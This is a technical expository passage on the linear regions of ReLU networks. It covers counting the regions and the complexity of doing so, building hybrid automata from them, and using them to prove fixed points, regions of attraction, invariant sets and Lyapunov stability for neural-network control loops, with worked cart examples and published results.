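García Soto and Prabhakar ran their algorithm on randomly generated networks and reported the theoretical bound next to the number of regions they found. Each bound is a power of two whose exponent is the number of units.

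| Layers | Units | Bound | Regions found | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 8 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 11 | 2,048 | 13 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.05 million | 205 | 12 |
| 5 | 23 | 8.39 million | 10 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 33.6 million | 6,519 | 18 |
| 5 | 28 | 268 million | 12,787 | 138 |

The counts are far below 2^N, partly because 2^N is a crude upper bound. A single layer of 28 units with four inputs, for example, can have at most 24,158 regions, so a count of 12,787 would not be surprising. The table does not list the number of inputs, so a fairer comparison is not possible. The counts may also be somewhat too high, since the same algorithm listed eight pieces for the controller with five regions.

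The most striking row is the one with 23 units and 10 regions. A network with two more units and the same number of layers had 6,519. García Soto and Prabhakar conclude that there is in general no correlation between a network's size and its number of regions. That seems too strong as a general claim, given the results on averages. Their networks have at most eight units per layer, so a layer can easily be off, or nearly off, over most of the input space, and later layers would then add few or no regions there. In wider networks a whole layer is much less likely to switch off, and size predicts the count quite well.

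Running time depends on the number of regions and hardly at all on the number of units. The network with 10 regions took half a second, and the one with 12,787 took over two minutes. Almost all of that time was spent combining layers. Splitting the input space of each layer separately took about 0.02 seconds.

### Six definitions, six counts

The number of regions also depends on how a region is defined. Stargalla and colleagues prove that the six definitions they collected always give counts in the same order, from largest to smallest. The first four definitions all give different counts for their network for max(−y, min(0, −x)), which has five wedges and two rays.

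| Definition | What counts as one region | Count for this network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with one activation pattern, even if they form only a ray | 7 |
| Proper activation region | The same, but without rays, points and other sets that have no area | 5 |
| Convex region | One polyhedron in the smallest set of polyhedra that covers the space with one law on each | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest connected open set with one law | 3 |
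| Closed connected region | The same, with its edges included | 3 |
| Affine region | All inputs with one law, even in separate places | 3 |

The convex count is 4 because it takes two convex wedges to cover the region where the output is −y. In another of their examples the last three counts also differ, with nine open connected regions, eight closed ones and seven affine ones. The closed definition includes the edges, so it joins two areas with the same law if they touch along a line or at a point.

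The cart's three linear regions are open connected regions. Counting affine regions instead gives the number of distinct laws an engineer would have to check. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem and Gaines and Bi's counts both concern activation regions with a non-empty interior, so they can be compared directly. The number of such activation regions is an upper limit on the number of open connected regions.

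### How hard is it to count?

For a single hidden layer in general position, the formula gives the exact count. Counting is harder when the hyperplanes are not in general position, for example when many of them meet at one point. Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is then #P-hard under all six definitions, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Computer scientists do not expect to find a fast method for that. The proof turns a set of hyperplanes through the origin into a network with one region for each piece into which they cut space. A fast way to count regions would therefore also count the pieces, which is already known to be #P-hard.

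Under the last four definitions, even deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one region is NP-complete. The proof starts from a logical formula with n true-or-false variables and builds a network with n inputs. Each corner of the unit cube, where every input is 0 or 1, represents one assignment of the variables. The network outputs zero everywhere except in a small area around each corner whose assignment makes the formula true. It therefore has one region if no assignment makes the formula true, and at least two otherwise. A fast way to tell these cases apart would also quickly decide whether any logical formula can be true, which is the standard example of a problem with no known fast solution.

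Even approximate counting is hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, for networks with three or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to guarantee an estimate within a factor of 2^n. Their results do not rule out exact counts for small networks, since one can always check all 2^N activation patterns. This takes little memory, but the time grows exponentially with N. The results also describe worst-case networks, constructed to be hard to count. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that networks trained with standard methods may allow faster algorithms, since they appear to have fewer regions.

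In practice, people count regions by moving from each region to its neighbours. Gaines and Bi start from the activation pattern of any one input. For each unit, they solve a small optimisation problem to check whether that unit's boundary forms a face of the region. If it does, switching that unit gives the pattern of a neighbouring region, which they add to a queue. This takes about one optimisation problem per unit per region, so a network with 64 units and five million regions needs about 320 million of them. Their largest networks took up to twelve hours on 32 processors. For a network with eight inputs and 128 units, trained to predict Californian house prices, they gave up after eight million regions.

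### How the regions fit together

The same search records which regions share a face. Gaines and Bi prove two results about the resulting map, excluding special cases such as exactly parallel boundaries, which random weights almost never produce.

On average, a region has at most 2n neighbours, where n is the number of inputs, regardless of the network's width and depth. The same bound holds in a grid, where a square has four neighbours and a cube has six. The proof uses the fact that each face belongs to two regions, so the average number of neighbours is twice the number of faces divided by the number of regions. Gaines and Bi then add the units' boundaries one at a time and show that the number of faces never exceeds n times the number of regions. In their trained networks with four layers of 16 units, the average was 3.94 for two inputs and 9.80 for five.

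However many regions a two-state controller has, each borders on only about four others on average. This is encouraging for an operator, because there are usually few candidates for the next region. But in networks trained on real data, Gaines and Bi found that the regions containing training data tended to have more neighbours than the rest. If controllers are similar, the states that come up every day may lie in regions with more neighbours than average.

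The other result limits how many faces one has to cross to travel between the two regions that are farthest apart. With L layers of width m, the number is at most (m + 1)^L, whatever the number of inputs. A straight path crosses each first-layer boundary at most once. Inside each first-layer region the second-layer boundaries are also flat, so one need cross each of them at most once there, and so on through the layers. The measured distances were much shorter than this limit. For four layers of 16 units, the longest was about 81 crossings with two inputs and about 71 with five, even though the network with five inputs had more than two thousand times as many regions.

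### State dimension and depth

Gaines and Bi's counts can also be used to directly test the claim that depth matters little. They trained networks to sort points into three clusters and averaged each count over five runs. The formula columns below give the exact number of regions for a single layer with the same total number of units.

| Layers of 16 units | Two inputs: counted | Two inputs: formula | Five inputs: counted | Five inputs: formula |
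|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137 | 137 | 6,885 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 541 | 529 | 269,000 | 242,825 |
| 3 | 1,141 | 1,177 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million |
| 4 | 2,128 | 2,081 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million |

For two inputs, the single-layer formula gives a region count within about 4 percent of the deep networks' average, and for five inputs it is within a factor of two. The folding construction shows that a network with two inputs and four layers of 16 units could have 36 million regions, but the trained networks of this size had about 2,100.

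Adding layers raises the count in this table mainly because each layer adds 16 units. With the same total number of units, the layered networks sometimes had slightly more regions than a single layer would and sometimes fewer. Splitting the units into layers of only four clearly lowered the count. With two inputs, 16 units gave 137 regions in one layer, 135 in two layers of eight and 88 in four layers of four. With five inputs, the counts were 6,885, about 5,800 and about 1,200. The bottleneck effect probably contributes to the drop in these very narrow networks.

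The number of inputs has a much larger effect. For a network with four layers of 16 units, going from two inputs to five multiplied the count by more than two thousand. The count grows this fast because it is roughly N^n/n! for N units and n inputs, so each extra input multiplies it by about N/(n + 1). Doubling the number of units multiplies the count by about 2^n, which is 4 with two inputs and about 1,000 with ten.

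In control, n is usually the number of state variables, which the plant largely fixes, while the engineer chooses the size of the network. Feeding the network a target or a changing constraint also raises n, and a low-rank first layer, like the cart's, reduces the effective n. A rigid aircraft has twelve state variables for position, velocity, orientation and rotation. A controller that takes all twelve, with a single layer of 64 units, has about 4.2 trillion regions. Based on smaller cases, rearranging those units into several layers would change that number by a modest factor, whereas leaving out one of the twelve variables would divide it by more than four.

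## How is a hybrid automaton built from the regions?

A person wrote down the thermostat's two modes, but a program has to write the automaton for a trained network with hundreds of regions. *Neural Abstractions* explains how. Abate and colleagues wanted to prove that systems with nonlinear equations of motion, such as a jet engine or a steam governor, stay out of unsafe states. Tools for hybrid automata work best when the equation in each mode is affine, so the researchers trained a ReLU network to imitate the equation of motion. Unlike a controller, which outputs a command, this network takes the state x as input and outputs an estimate of how fast x is changing.

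### A network that stands in for the plant

Suppose the true motion is dx/dt = f(x) and the trained network computes N(x). Close agreement at the training points doesn't guarantee close agreement everywhere. Abate and colleagues therefore use a solver called dReal, which can reason about a formula over all real numbers at once, to search the whole domain for a state where the error exceeds a bound ε. If the solver finds one, they add that state and some points near it to the training data and train again. Once it proves that no such state exists, they know that the real system always obeys

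dx/dt = N(x) + e, where the size of e is at most ε

The error e can vary over time in any way within its bound. Every real trajectory satisfies this equation, with e equal to f(x) − N(x) at each moment. So if no solution of the equation can reach an unsafe state, the real system can't either. The equation also allows motions that the real system never makes, so a failed check may be a false alarm.

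Each activation pattern that occurs somewhere in the domain becomes a mode. The mode's invariant is the part of the activation region inside the domain. Its flow is dx/dt = Kx + k + e, where K and k are computed from the network's weights using the same masked matrix products as for a controller's law.

These modes are activation regions, so two neighbours with the same law remain two modes. Any pattern with a non-empty polyhedron also gets a mode, even one that holds only along a ray, like two of the seven in Stargalla and colleagues' network. A list for an operator would leave out these duplicates and ray patterns. Each state would have one future if there were no error term, but the error term lets the automaton pass through several different sequences of modes from the same state. The real system may follow only one of them.

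### Which transitions exist

The automaton needs a transition from one mode to another if their polyhedra share a face and the flow carries the state across that face at some point. States cross wherever the flow has a positive inner product with the face's normal vector that points into the second polyhedron.

The cart's transitions depend on the direction in which its state crosses each boundary. The plant is linear, so the automaton has no error term. The domain is all states with d between 0 and 12 and v between 0 and 4, where the cart is short of the mark and not moving away from it. The quantity s = d − 2v changes at the rate −v − 2u. On the boundary between "accelerate" and "ease", u is 1, so the rate is −v − 2, which is always negative in the domain. The cart can therefore go from "accelerate" to "ease" but never back. On the boundary between "ease" and "brake", u is −1 and the rate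 is 2 − v. A cart moving faster than 2 metres per second crosses into "brake", and a slower one crosses back into "ease", so the automaton has three transitions in total.

In practice, Abate and colleagues use a rule that takes less computation. Their program adds a transition between two modes whenever the polyhedra share at least one vertex, regardless of the flow. On the cart's domain this gives four transitions, including an extra one from "ease" to "accelerate" that no cart in the domain can make.

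The vertex rule, which takes less computation, also links regions that touch only at a corner. Where two boundaries cross in a plane, four regions meet at a point. Each shares an edge with two of the others and only the point with the third, so a trajectory can pass directly between diagonally opposite regions only by hitting that point exactly. In García Soto and Prabhakar's controller, five wedges meet at the origin. If that control loop ran in continuous time, it would have at most ten transitions across edges, but the vertex rule would give it twenty. The excess grows quickly with the number of state variables. In a three-dimensional grid of cubes, each cube has 6 neighbours across its faces and 26 that touch it at least at a corner. In a five-dimensional grid, the figures are 10 and 242.

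Surplus transitions can't make a safety proof wrong, because they only add possible behaviour. But they give the verification tool more cases to check, and they would make the automaton a poor guide for an operator who wants to know which mode can come next.

### When the network is the controller

If the controller acts continuously on a linear plant, the same translation works without the error term, and the flow in each mode is the closed-loop equation for that region. With a nonlinear plant the flows are nonlinear, so a tool that requires affine flows can't use them directly. One solution is to train a second ReLU network to approximate the plant, since composing two ReLU networks gives another ReLU network.

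Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, did this in discrete time for an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera. They chained a network that predicts the camera image, one that sets the rudder and one that predicts the next state. The combined network has 93,298 regions, all for states within five metres of the centreline and 15 degrees of the runway's direction. The regions depend on all three networks, so moving to a new region does not always change the controller's law. They added no error term either, so their results are exact for the learned model but guarantee nothing about the aircraft itself.

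Abate and colleagues point out another difference, that a controller acts only at sampling times. The automaton then needs two more continuous variables, a clock and the command the controller is holding. It also needs transitions that change the values of variables. *Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems* (Jiang, 2023) gives a general definition that allows this, in which each transition has a relation between the values just before and just after it.

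Suppose the cart's controller samples ten times a second. In every mode, d falls at the rate v, v rises at the rate u, u stays constant and the clock runs. The invariant in every mode is that the clock reads at most 0.1 seconds. When the clock reaches 0.1 seconds, the automaton takes the transition for the region that contains the current state, which sets u to the new command and resets the clock to zero.

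The three modes now have identical flows, and the control laws are in the transitions. An engineer could equally draw one mode with three transitions that lead back to it. So for a sampled controller, the number of formal modes depends partly on how one draws the automaton, although the number of control laws does not. Anyone who wants to present the formal modes to an operator has to choose between these drawings.

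With sampling, a transition can also join regions that don't touch, as when a slowly sampled cart skips "ease", so a program must consider every pair. Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems*, studied a loop under model predictive control, in which the controller plans its next ten commands at every step. This kind of control law is also piecewise affine, and theirs had 211 regions, or 44,521 ordered pairs. A standard stability analysis took 39 seconds, and all but 0.25 seconds went into finding which modes lead to which. The runway model would have 8.7 billion pairs.

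The modes of an automaton need not correspond to control laws. Jiang describes a tool called Verisig, which handles networks of smooth, S-shaped sigmoid units. The sigmoid function solves a quadratic differential equation, so the continuous flow within a mode can compute it. Verisig turns a network with L layers into an automaton with only L + 1 modes. These modes track the computation's progress through the layers, so knowing which one is active would not help an operator.

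### Finding the regions

To build the automaton, a program needs a list of the activation patterns that occur. It can check each pattern by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, to find whether any state satisfies all of the pattern's inequalities. A network with N units has 2^N possible patterns, so testing them all would take about 268 million linear programs for a network of 28 units, the largest that Abate and colleagues used in their safety proofs.

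Abate and colleagues avoid most of these with a tree search. The algorithm starts with the whole domain and the first unit. It solves two linear programs to check whether any state turns the unit on and whether any state turns it off. If both are possible, the unit's boundary cuts the domain in two, and the algorithm continues with one part and sets the other aside. If only one is possible, it fixes the unit that way and moves on to the next. When it has dealt with every unit, it stores the pattern and returns to the part it set aside most recently.

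For the cart, the first unit splits the domain at s = −1. Below −1, the second unit can't be on, so the search drops the pattern 01. Above −1, the second unit splits the states again at s = 1. The search uses six linear programs here, more than the four needed to test every pattern, but it saves work on larger networks. At each unit, it keeps at most as many non-empty parts as there are final regions, so it needs at most two linear programs per unit per region. The network with 28 units had 12 modes, so the search needs at most 672 linear programs.

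Vincent and Schwager's algorithm, Reachable Polyhedral Marching, moves from each region to its neighbours, much as Gaines and Bi's search does. It starts from the region around a single state. Finding a region's faces takes at worst one linear program per unit, but a quick bounding-box test can first remove up to 90 percent of the redundant inequalities. All regions are connected through shared faces, so the algorithm finds every one.

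Working out the neighbour's pattern takes care because several units can switch at the same face. Flipping only the unit whose boundary forms the face can therefore give the wrong pattern. Suppose the cart's network had a second layer with a unit that copies the output of the first unit. When s falls below −1, the first unit turns off and its output becomes zero, so the copy turns off too. Flipping only the first unit would produce a pattern that no state has. Vincent and Schwager prove a rule for finding the correct pattern. Any unit whose inequality describes a different boundary keeps its setting. For a unit whose inequality coincides with the face, the algorithm recomputes the inequality on the far side and sets the unit to match.

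García Soto and Prabhakar's algorithm splits each layer's input space separately, then combines the layers in pairs by matching every piece of one with every piece of the next. Many of these combinations are empty, and the algorithm discards them. In their example with five regions, each layer has four pieces, which makes 16 combinations, and eight remain in the published list.

How the layers are grouped doesn't affect the result, so with four layers a program can combine layers 1 and 2 on one processor and layers 3 and 4 on another, then join the two results. This grouping also saves work after retraining. If only layer 4 changes, the program has to redo two combinations, compared with three if it had started with layers 3 and 4 and added the others one at a time. With pairwise grouping, the number of combinations to redo when one layer changes grows with the logarithm of the number of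 layers rather than linearly.

Vincent and Schwager criticise layer-by-layer methods for having to keep every intermediate piece in memory and producing no results until they finish. Reachable Polyhedral Marching only has to keep the activation patterns in memory, since it can write each finished region to disk, and stopping it early still leaves a partial list of regions. The tree search also produces finished regions one at a time.

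This saves a lot of time when one region is enough to answer a question. Vincent and Schwager tested four collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 units. Two violated a safety rule, and Vincent and Schwager's algorithm found a violation in 0.01 seconds, while the fastest exact layer-by-layer method took 5 to 7 seconds. For the two networks that satisfied the rule, the algorithm had to check every region and took about twice as long as the layer-by-layer method (20 seconds against 9, and 32 against 17).

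With every method, the work grows with the number of regions. The runway model took 44 hours, or about 1.7 seconds per region. García Soto and Prabhakar's largest example took about a hundredth of a second per region, but its network had only 28 units, and each region of a bigger network has more inequalities to check.

### How large an automaton can the tools handle?

Abate and colleagues passed their automata to SpaceEx, a tool for hybrid automata with affine flows. SpaceEx computes a set that contains every state the automaton can reach within a time limit, and checks whether that set includes any unsafe states. They compared SpaceEx with Flow\*, an established tool that works on nonlinear equations directly. The time limits ranged from 1 to 2 units of simulated time.

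| System | State variables | Hidden units | Modes | Total time (s) | SpaceEx check (s) | Flow\* (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 10 + 16 | 8 | 215 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Steam governor | 3 | 12 | 29 | 219 | 0.5 | 62 |
| Exponential | 2 | 14 + 14 | 12 | 308 | 3.3 | failed after 1,034 |
| Water tank | 1 | 12 | 6 | 49 | 0.05 | no result |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 19 | 5.5 | no result |
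| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | 12 + 10 | 32 | 59 | 5.1 | no result |

The automata proved all six systems safe. Abate and colleagues describe the method as comparable to Flow\*, which is fair as to what it can prove, but Flow\* was much faster on the two systems that both methods could handle. The automata are most useful where Flow\* fails, as in the last two systems, whose equations have infinitely steep slopes.

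Most of the time went into training the network and proving the error bound. For the jet engine, the proof alone took 194 of the 215 seconds. A ReLU controller on a linear plant needs no such proof, so only the SpaceEx check time is relevant, and that never exceeded six seconds.

The mode counts are low partly because the domains are small boxes that many of the units' boundaries do not cross. A single layer of 12 units with three inputs would normally have 299 regions over the whole space, but the steam governor's automaton has 29 modes.

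Trained networks also give smaller error bounds than the traditional method with a similar number of modes. That method cuts the domain into equal triangles (or their equivalents in higher dimensions) and uses one affine formula in each. For the jet engine, eight triangles gave an error bound of 1.33, while networks with nine regions on average gave 0.11. For the steam governor, 24 pieces gave 3.58, while networks with about 27 regions gave 0.27. Some of this gap may come from the triangles' bound, which is a general formula based on the equation's curvature and can overstate the true error. But much of the advantage is probably real, because training can put boundaries where the equation bends and a regular mesh can't.

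The automaton needs to have few modes because, according to Abate and colleagues, tools for hybrid automata are designed for models that rarely have more than a hundred discrete states. They base this on a 2021 report from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for such tools, and newer tools may handle more. They also say that large numbers of modes are a significant challenge for SpaceEx, and that Flow\* had difficulty with the number of modes in their automata, none of which had more than 32. One reason many modes are difficult to handle is that a set of states can straddle a boundary between modes. The tool then has to follow each part separately under a different flow, and the parts can split again at the next boundary.

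Even a small ReLU controller can have about a hundred modes. With a single hidden layer and no restriction on the domain, the region formula gives 92 regions for 13 units and two inputs, 93 for 8 units and three inputs, and 99 for 7 units and four inputs. A controller with 64 units far exceeds the hundred-mode limit unless its domain is very small or a smaller network replaces it first.

Tools that work directly on the list of regions, without building an automaton, can handle more regions. Vincent and Schwager report that earlier methods for computing regions of attraction (the starting states from which a loop settles) had handled piecewise affine systems with about a thousand regions. They computed a region of attraction for the runway model, which has 93,298 regions.

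### Encodings that list no modes

Chen and colleagues avoid the list altogether. Like Serra and colleagues in their method for counting regions, they give each ReLU unit one variable t that can only be 0 or 1, and they tie it to the unit with a few inequalities. Let z be the unit's weighted input, y its output, and l and h the lowest and highest values that z can take in the domain. Then y = max(0, z) is equivalent to

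y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z − l(1 − t), y ≤ h·t

If t is 1, the second and third inequalities force y to equal z, and the first requires z ≥ 0, so the unit is on. If t is 0, the first and last force y to be zero, and the second requires z ≤ 0, so the unit is off. For the cart's first unit, z = s + 1 lies between −7 and 13 on the domain above, so the last two inequalities are y ≤ z + 7(1 − t) and y ≤ 13t.

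Writing this for every unit and adding the plant's equation gives a complete description of the closed loop, including all its switching, without listing the modes. A mixed-integer solver can then search this description for a state with some property, such as leading to an unsafe state. The solver discards the impossible pattern 01 as soon as it tries it, because that pattern would require s to be at most −1 and at least 1.

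Encoding the network unit by unit takes one binary variable per unit, however many regions the network has. Gaines and Bi's trained networks with four layers of 16 units had an average of about 2,100 regions with two inputs and about five million with five inputs, but each network needs only 64 binary variables. Encoding the same network region by region would take one binary variable per region.

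Fewer binary variables don't guarantee a faster answer, since in the worst case a solver has to try exponentially many combinations. Chen and colleagues compared two descriptions of a predictive controller that is not a neural network. The first used 211 binary variables, one for each region, and the stability analysis took 4,380 seconds. The second left the regions implicit, which reduced the binary variables to 64 and the time to 369 seconds. But the standard analysis, which went through all 211 regions explicitly, took only 39 seconds. Listing the modes can therefore be the quickest option for a loop with a few hundred of them, while implicit encodings are more attractive when there are too many to list.

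Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, use the same number of binary variables in a geometric form. A zonotope is the set of all points reached by starting at a centre point and adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by any factor between −1 and 1. With two vectors in a plane, it is a parallelogram. A hybrid zonotope also has some vectors whose factors can only be −1 or 1, and it may impose linear equations on the factors. Each choice of the binary factors gives one convex piece, so one hybrid zonotope can describe a union of many pieces.

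The graph of max(0, z), for z between −a and a, consists of a flat segment and a sloping one. Ortiz and colleagues take a parallelogram whose bottom edge is the flat segment and whose right edge is the sloping one. They then place two copies of it, one touching the original only along the bottom edge and the other only along the right edge. A single binary factor chooses between the copies, and the chosen copy overlaps the original in exactly the flat segment ("off") or the sloping one ("on"). Joining all N units describes the whole network exactly, with N binary factors, 4N continuous factors and 3N equations.

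This description is itself a set, so passing it through the plant's equation gives the set of possible next states. The network's part of the description stays the same when the starting states change. Each further time step adds another N binary factors.

Very few combinations of the binary factors are possible. One of their networks, with 40 units and two inputs, has 2^40 combinations, or about a trillion, and 829 of them satisfy the equations. Another, with 12 units, imitates a predictive controller for a point that moves along a line, which is nearly the cart's task. Of its 4,096 combinations, 32 are possible.

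Ortiz and colleagues then followed this second loop for five steps from a small square of starting states, with position between 2.5 and 3 and velocity between −0.25 and 0.25. Five steps with 12 units take 60 binary factors, which allow more than 10^18 combinations. Only eight of these were possible, and each is a different sequence of control laws. The description links each final state to its starting state, so they could also draw the lines that divide the starting square into the parts that produce each sequence.

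## What can be proved about a control loop from its regions?

Ortiz and colleagues could predict where their loop would be after five steps. Engineers usually want to know how a loop behaves over all future time, such as whether an aircraft will return to the runway's centreline and stay there. A list of regions makes it possible to prove such properties because the loop follows one affine law inside each region, and the long-run behaviour of a single affine law is easy to work out.

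### Resting points

Suppose that in one region the loop follows x(t+1) = Cx(t) + c. A fixed point is a state where the loop stays put, so it satisfies x = Cx + c, or

(I − C)x = c

where I is the identity matrix. Vincent and Schwager solve these linear equations once for each region. If the solution lies inside the region, the loop has a fixed point there. A solution outside the region means nothing, because a different law applies at that state.

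The eigenvalues of C are the factors by which a small deviation from the fixed point grows or shrinks at each step. If they all have magnitude below 1, the fixed point is stable and the loop returns to it.

Take the cart with a controller that samples ten times a second. In the "ease" region its next state is

next d = 0.995d − 0.09v, next v = 0.1d + 0.8v

The only fixed point of this law is d = 0, v = 0, where the cart is at rest on the mark. At that point, s = 0, which is inside the region. The eigenvalues are 0.92 and 0.875, so the point is stable. The speed rises by 0.1 at every step in "accelerate" and falls by 0.1 at every step in "brake", so neither region has a fixed point, and the cart can rest only on the mark.

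### Growing a region of attraction

The eigenvalue test covers only small deviations from the fixed point, and it doesn't bound their size. Vincent and Schwager therefore start from a seed, a polyhedron around the fixed point that lies inside one region and that the loop's state never leaves once inside.

For the cart, each step multiplies d − 0.75v by 0.92 and d − 1.2v by 0.875, the two eigenvalues. If both quantities start between −0.2 and 0.2, they stay there and go to zero. The states that meet this condition form the seed, a parallelogram in which s lies between −0.92 and 0.92, so the cart never leaves "ease". The seed includes a cart at rest 0.2 metres from the mark and one about 0.87 metres away that is approaching at about 0.89 metres per second.

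Any state whose successor lies in the seed must also settle. If the seed is the set of states with Hx ≤ h, then a state x in a given region lands in it when H(Cx + c) ≤ h, which is the same as

HCx ≤ h − Hc

These inequalities again describe a polyhedron, and its overlap with the region is the part of the region that leads into the seed. The union of these overlaps across all regions is a larger region of attraction, and the procedure can be repeated from there. For the cart, the first step back widens the parallelogram by 9 percent in one direction and 14 percent in the other. Within two steps it extends beyond "ease", and the laws of the neighbouring regions determine how it grows from there. Every intermediate set is a valid region of attraction, so the procedure can stop after any step.

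Vincent and Schwager first tried this on a van der Pol oscillator run in reverse time. Its states spiral in to the origin if they start inside a certain closed curve and escape if they start outside, so the true region of attraction was known in advance. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units to predict the state a tenth of a second later. The network had 248 regions and a stable fixed point near the origin. As they went back more steps, from 5 to 10 and up to 30, the regions of attraction they computed came closer to the true curve.

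Chaining ten copies of the network into one let the search go back ten steps at once. The chained network has 33,946 regions, but the search had to visit only 2,735 of them and took one minute instead of 16. This was possible because the network happens to be a homeomorphism, meaning that it never sends two states to the same successor and its inverse is continuous. The states that lead into a connected set therefore also form a connected set, so the search can work outwards from the seed and ignore every region that doesn't border the part already found.

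A simple test for this property uses the matrices C of all the regions. It takes the determinant of the top-left 1 × 1 block of each matrix, then the 2 × 2 block, and so on up to the full matrix. If, for each block size, the determinants are non-zero and have the same sign in every region, the loop is a homeomorphism. García Soto and Prabhakar's loop with five regions fails because the full determinant is negative in the lower-right region and positive in the upper-right one. The loop folds the plane along the edge between them, so some pairs of states have the same successor. Vincent and Schwager were surprised by how many of their trained networks passed, because their training had not encouraged it.

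The runway model also passed. In it the aircraft taxis at five metres per second, and each step lasts a fifth of a second. Vincent and Schwager found that the model has three fixed points, two stable and one unstable, so the modelled aircraft can settle in two different places depending on where it starts. They grew a region of attraction around each stable point for 51 steps, or about ten seconds of taxiing. They merged the polyhedra into as few as they could at every step and were left with 13,805.

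This is probably the best evidence that regions are useful for proofs. Simulations could have missed the second stable point, but solving the equations in every region finds every fixed point in a region's interior. Vincent and Schwager don't treat fixed points that lie on a boundary or aren't unique.

The backward step can also check a single decision. Vincent and Schwager tested the four collision-avoidance networks against Property 3, a safety rule that the network must never announce "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They searched for inputs that lead to the forbidden outputs. Besides the layer-by-layer method, they ran two general verification programs for neural networks, Marabou and the older Reluplex. On the two networks that violated the rule, Marabou took 0.7 and 1.5 seconds and Reluplex took 2 and 4 seconds, far longer than Vincent and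 Schwager's program. On the two safe networks, Marabou took up to twice as long as their program and Reluplex nearly twelve times as long. These proofs cover only what the network advises at one moment, not what happens after the pilot responds.

### Sets that a loop never leaves

Finding an invariant set that contains no unsafe states is enough to prove safety, even if the loop never settles. An invariant set is a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside. The regions of attraction above are invariant because they grow from an invariant seed.

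The idea also applies before anyone has chosen a controller. A set is control invariant if, from each of its states, some allowed command keeps the next state in the set. Vincent and Schwager computed such a set for a pendulum with a motor at its pivot, using a 217-region network trained to predict the next state from the angle, speed and motor torque. The motor could supply at most 5 newton-metres of torque and gravity exerts up to 9.81, so the motor can hold the pendulum still only within about 31 degrees of upright or of hanging straight down.

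For this they used MPT3, a Matlab toolbox. It starts with every state in the domain and removes those from which no allowed torque leads back into the set. Some of the remaining states may have relied on moving to the removed ones, so it repeats this until no more are removed. The process took 61 rounds and ten hours and produced a set of 958 polyhedra. Unlike a growing region of attraction, the shrinking set gives no guarantee until it stops changing.

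The result has three separate pieces. In the middle one, the motor can keep the pendulum from falling all the way down. In the other two, the pendulum hangs on one side or the other, and the motor can keep it from passing through the lowest point, which the model does not allow, but can't lift it back up. A method that searches for a single convex set could not have found all three.

Vincent and Schwager also describe a version for disturbances such as gusts of wind. It starts from a known invariant set and considers each combination of state and command that leads there. It discards a combination if any allowed disturbance would carry the loop out of the set. The states with at least one command left form the next, larger set.

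### Lyapunov functions

In García Soto and Prabhakar's loop, the origin is a corner of all five regions, so the test for fixed points inside a region doesn't apply. Checking the eigenvalues of the five laws separately wouldn't show whether the origin is stable, because a system that switches between stable laws can be unstable.

A Lyapunov function V gets round this. It assigns a number to each state, zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, and this number falls along every trajectory, much as friction drains the energy of a swinging pendulum. If such a function exists, the loop must settle. Here V = |x1| + |x2| works. In each of the five next-state formulas, add up the sizes of the two coefficients of x1, and do the same for x2. The largest of the ten sums is 0.17 + 0.71 = 0.88, in the left region. V therefore shrinks by at least 12 percent at every step, whichever region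 the state is in, and the loop settles from every starting state in the plane. (The left region's law is the plant's own, so this plant would settle without a controller.)

Few loops are this easy. Samanipour and Poonawala, in *Stability analysis and controller synthesis using single-hidden-layer ReLU neural networks*, let V be a ReLU network as well. They divide the state space along the boundaries of both the loop and V, so that inside each cell V = p·x + q and the state changes at the rate Ax + a. V then falls throughout the cell if

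p·(Ax + a) < 0 for every x in the cell except the resting point

For a cart that the controller steers continuously, one can try V = |d| + 2|d − v|, which takes four ReLU units. V has kinks along d = 0 and d = v, which cross where the cart is at rest on the mark. Some kinks must always meet at the resting point, because an affine function has no strict minimum in the interior of a cell. For carts that are short of the mark and not moving away from it, V behaves as follows:

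| Cell | V | Rate of change of V | Does V fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 3d − 2v | −3v − 2 | yes |
| Ease, d ≥ v | 3d − 2v | v − 2d | yes |
| Ease, d < v | 2v − d | 2d − 3v | yes |
| Brake, d ≥ v | 3d − 2v | 2 − 3v | yes |
| Brake, d < v | 2v − d | v − 2 | only below 2 m/s |

The fourth row isn't obvious, since 2 − 3v is positive for a slow cart. But in "brake" d is at most 2v − 1, and one can write

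2 − 3v = −1 − 3(2v − 1 − d) − 3(d − v)

Both brackets are at least zero in this cell, so the rate is at most −1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that a rewriting of this kind exists whenever such an inequality holds in a cell. We can therefore search for V by searching for its slopes and for multipliers like the two 3s here. If the kinks are fixed, a computer can do this quickly because the unknowns appear only in linear equations and inequalities.

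The last row shows a real problem. V rises at first for a cart two metres from the mark at three metres per second, which needs 4.5 metres to stop. V also rises for a cart that has overrun the mark at more than two-thirds of a metre per second. Since V can only fall elsewhere, a contour of V that avoids all these states encloses a region of attraction. Here that region includes a cart at rest only if it is within 0.44 metres of the mark, although a cart released from twelve metres also settles. This V is valid, but covering more of the states that settle requires a V with more kinks.

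Samanipour and Poonawala's algorithm adds the kinks automatically. V starts with the loop's boundaries, and the algorithm looks for slopes that satisfy all the inequalities. If none exist, it finds the slopes that come closest, adds units that split the cells where the inequalities fail, and tries again. They report five examples.

| System | State variables | Cells | Units in V | Listing the cells (s) | Computation (s) |
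|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive controller | 2 | 356 | 347 | 27 | 75 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 492 | 134 | 3.9 | 18 |
| Spring and mass, limited force | 3 | 926 | 64 | 2.2 | 30 |
| System with two affine laws | 4 | 160 | 26 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Pendulum, controller designed too | 2 | 904 | 216 | 11 | 208 |

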